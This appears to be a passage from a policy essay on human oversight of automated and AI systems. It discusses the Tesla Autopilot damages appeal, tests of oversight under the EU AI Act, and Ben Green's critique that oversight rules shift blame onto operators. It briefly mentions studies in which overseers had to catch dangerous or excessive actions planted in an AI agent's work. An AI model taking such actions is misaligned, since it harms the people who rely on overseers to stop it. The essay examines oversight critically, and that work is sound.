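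Others have joined the appeal on Tesla's side. In *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), Washington Legal Foundation stresses that the jury found the driver primarily responsible and argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to punish. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to cancel the award or at least limit punitive damages to three times compensatory damages, or about $129 million if the court counts only Tesla's share of the compensatory damages. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), business groups object that the verdict creates a duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features".

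The last objection has some force, since a jury that hears one case is poorly placed to decide what every car should contain. But following the rest of an industry is a weak defence if the whole industry is careless. Tesla could also have changed the name and the advertising without adding any hardware, so who misled the driver is a separate question from whether the car needed another sensor.

After the Tempe crash, prosecutors charged only the safety driver. The Florida jury gave the driver most of the fault but still held the designer liable, which fits the moral case better. However, the next designer can't tell from a 33% share of fault what to build, and the verdict came more than six years after the death.

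### Can anyone test whether oversight works?

Regulators would like to check that an interface works before a fatal accident shows that it doesn't. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) compare two ways of doing this in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* One is a cheap checklist audit, in which an auditor asks whether the system has a stop button and whether the overseer has been trained and told about automation bias. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) lists similar checks, such as confirming that a human can take control at any time. But a console could pass after its maker added a stop button and a leaflet, because the checklist doesn't cover how operators behave in use, such as late at night.

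The other way is to run an experiment in which overseers supervise the system for a set period while researchers record whether they notice bad outputs, intervene when necessary and overrule the decisions they should. Anthropic's study, which planted dangerous commands among ordinary ones, was close to such a test. Langer and colleagues warn that these studies need time and people trained in experimental methods, and that results from one workplace may not hold in another. Nobody has settled how often to repeat the experiments, for instance whether to do so after a software update or a change of staff.

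Article 14 sets no threshold for effective oversight, so even after a good experiment, an auditor can't tell whether stopping half of all dangerous actions is enough. Langer and colleagues argue that without concrete standards, companies can't be sure they comply, yet they can defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible one. They suggest using checklists, and adding experiments where a checklist gives no clear answer. That seems sensible for hiring software, but for a system that can kill people quickly, the experiment should come first, because a checklist may give a clear answer that is wrong.

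Proving a breach after an accident is also difficult. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that one bad decision rarely shows automation bias, since the person might have made the same mistake without the machine. They expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could look at how quickly an overseer approved each decision. Sometimes there is no agreed right answer to compare the decision with. If software invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview, the overseer and the provider may disagree about whether that is unfair.

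*An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) found that many of the tools that tell companies which rules apply to them stop helping once compliance requires evidence. It also found that human oversight is one of the subjects these tools cover less well.

### Rules that make bad systems look safe

Ben Green, a scholar of government algorithms, thinks the problem extends beyond testing. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some required human discretion, and some asked for "meaningful" oversight. Green found little evidence that people could do what any of them required. When people overrule an algorithm, they often do so in the wrong cases. American judges, for example, have frequently overridden recommendations to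 release defendants, and have often treated Black defendants more harshly than white ones with the same risk score.

Green's second criticism is that such rules let an agency praise its algorithm as more accurate than people, answer challenges by saying that a person checks every decision, and blame that person if something goes wrong. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man based on a false facial-recognition match, the vendors and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

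Green proposes shifting the burden to institutions. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing, with evidence that any planned human oversight works, and then get public approval.

His criticism applies only partly to the final AI Act. Besides the human oversight required by Article 14, the Act sets separate requirements on accuracy, data quality and risk management, so a provider can't lawfully sell an inaccurate system just because a human watches it. He also generalises from mixed evidence. People in Yan's experiment who decided on each action individually blocked most of the excessive ones, though far from reliably. His point about blame is harder to answer. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* reads Article 14 as requiring that ultimate responsibility remain with human operators. The article doesn't say this, and a company that adopted this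 reading could use a rule meant to protect the public to make an operator its moral crumple zone.

### Able to stop, but not feeling answerable

These rules mostly require that a person be able to understand, refuse or stop what a system does, and hardly address whether she feels answerable for it. Article 14 comes closest with its clause on automation bias, but that clause concerns how far she trusts the output. A console that computes the gate setting and offers an approve button and a working stop button could therefore comply fully, even though Berberian's experiment suggests it would weaken its operators' sense of agency.

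Lawmakers can fill this gap by requiring tests of what operators do in simulations. If an operator has twenty minutes, a clear view and a stop button, and still lets a release flood a tent, the interface fails the test, whether she trusted the program too much or felt that the release was none of her business. Requiring companies to make operators feel responsible would be a mistake, because inspectors would have to rely on questionnaires, and a company could raise its scores by adding buttons that do nothing.
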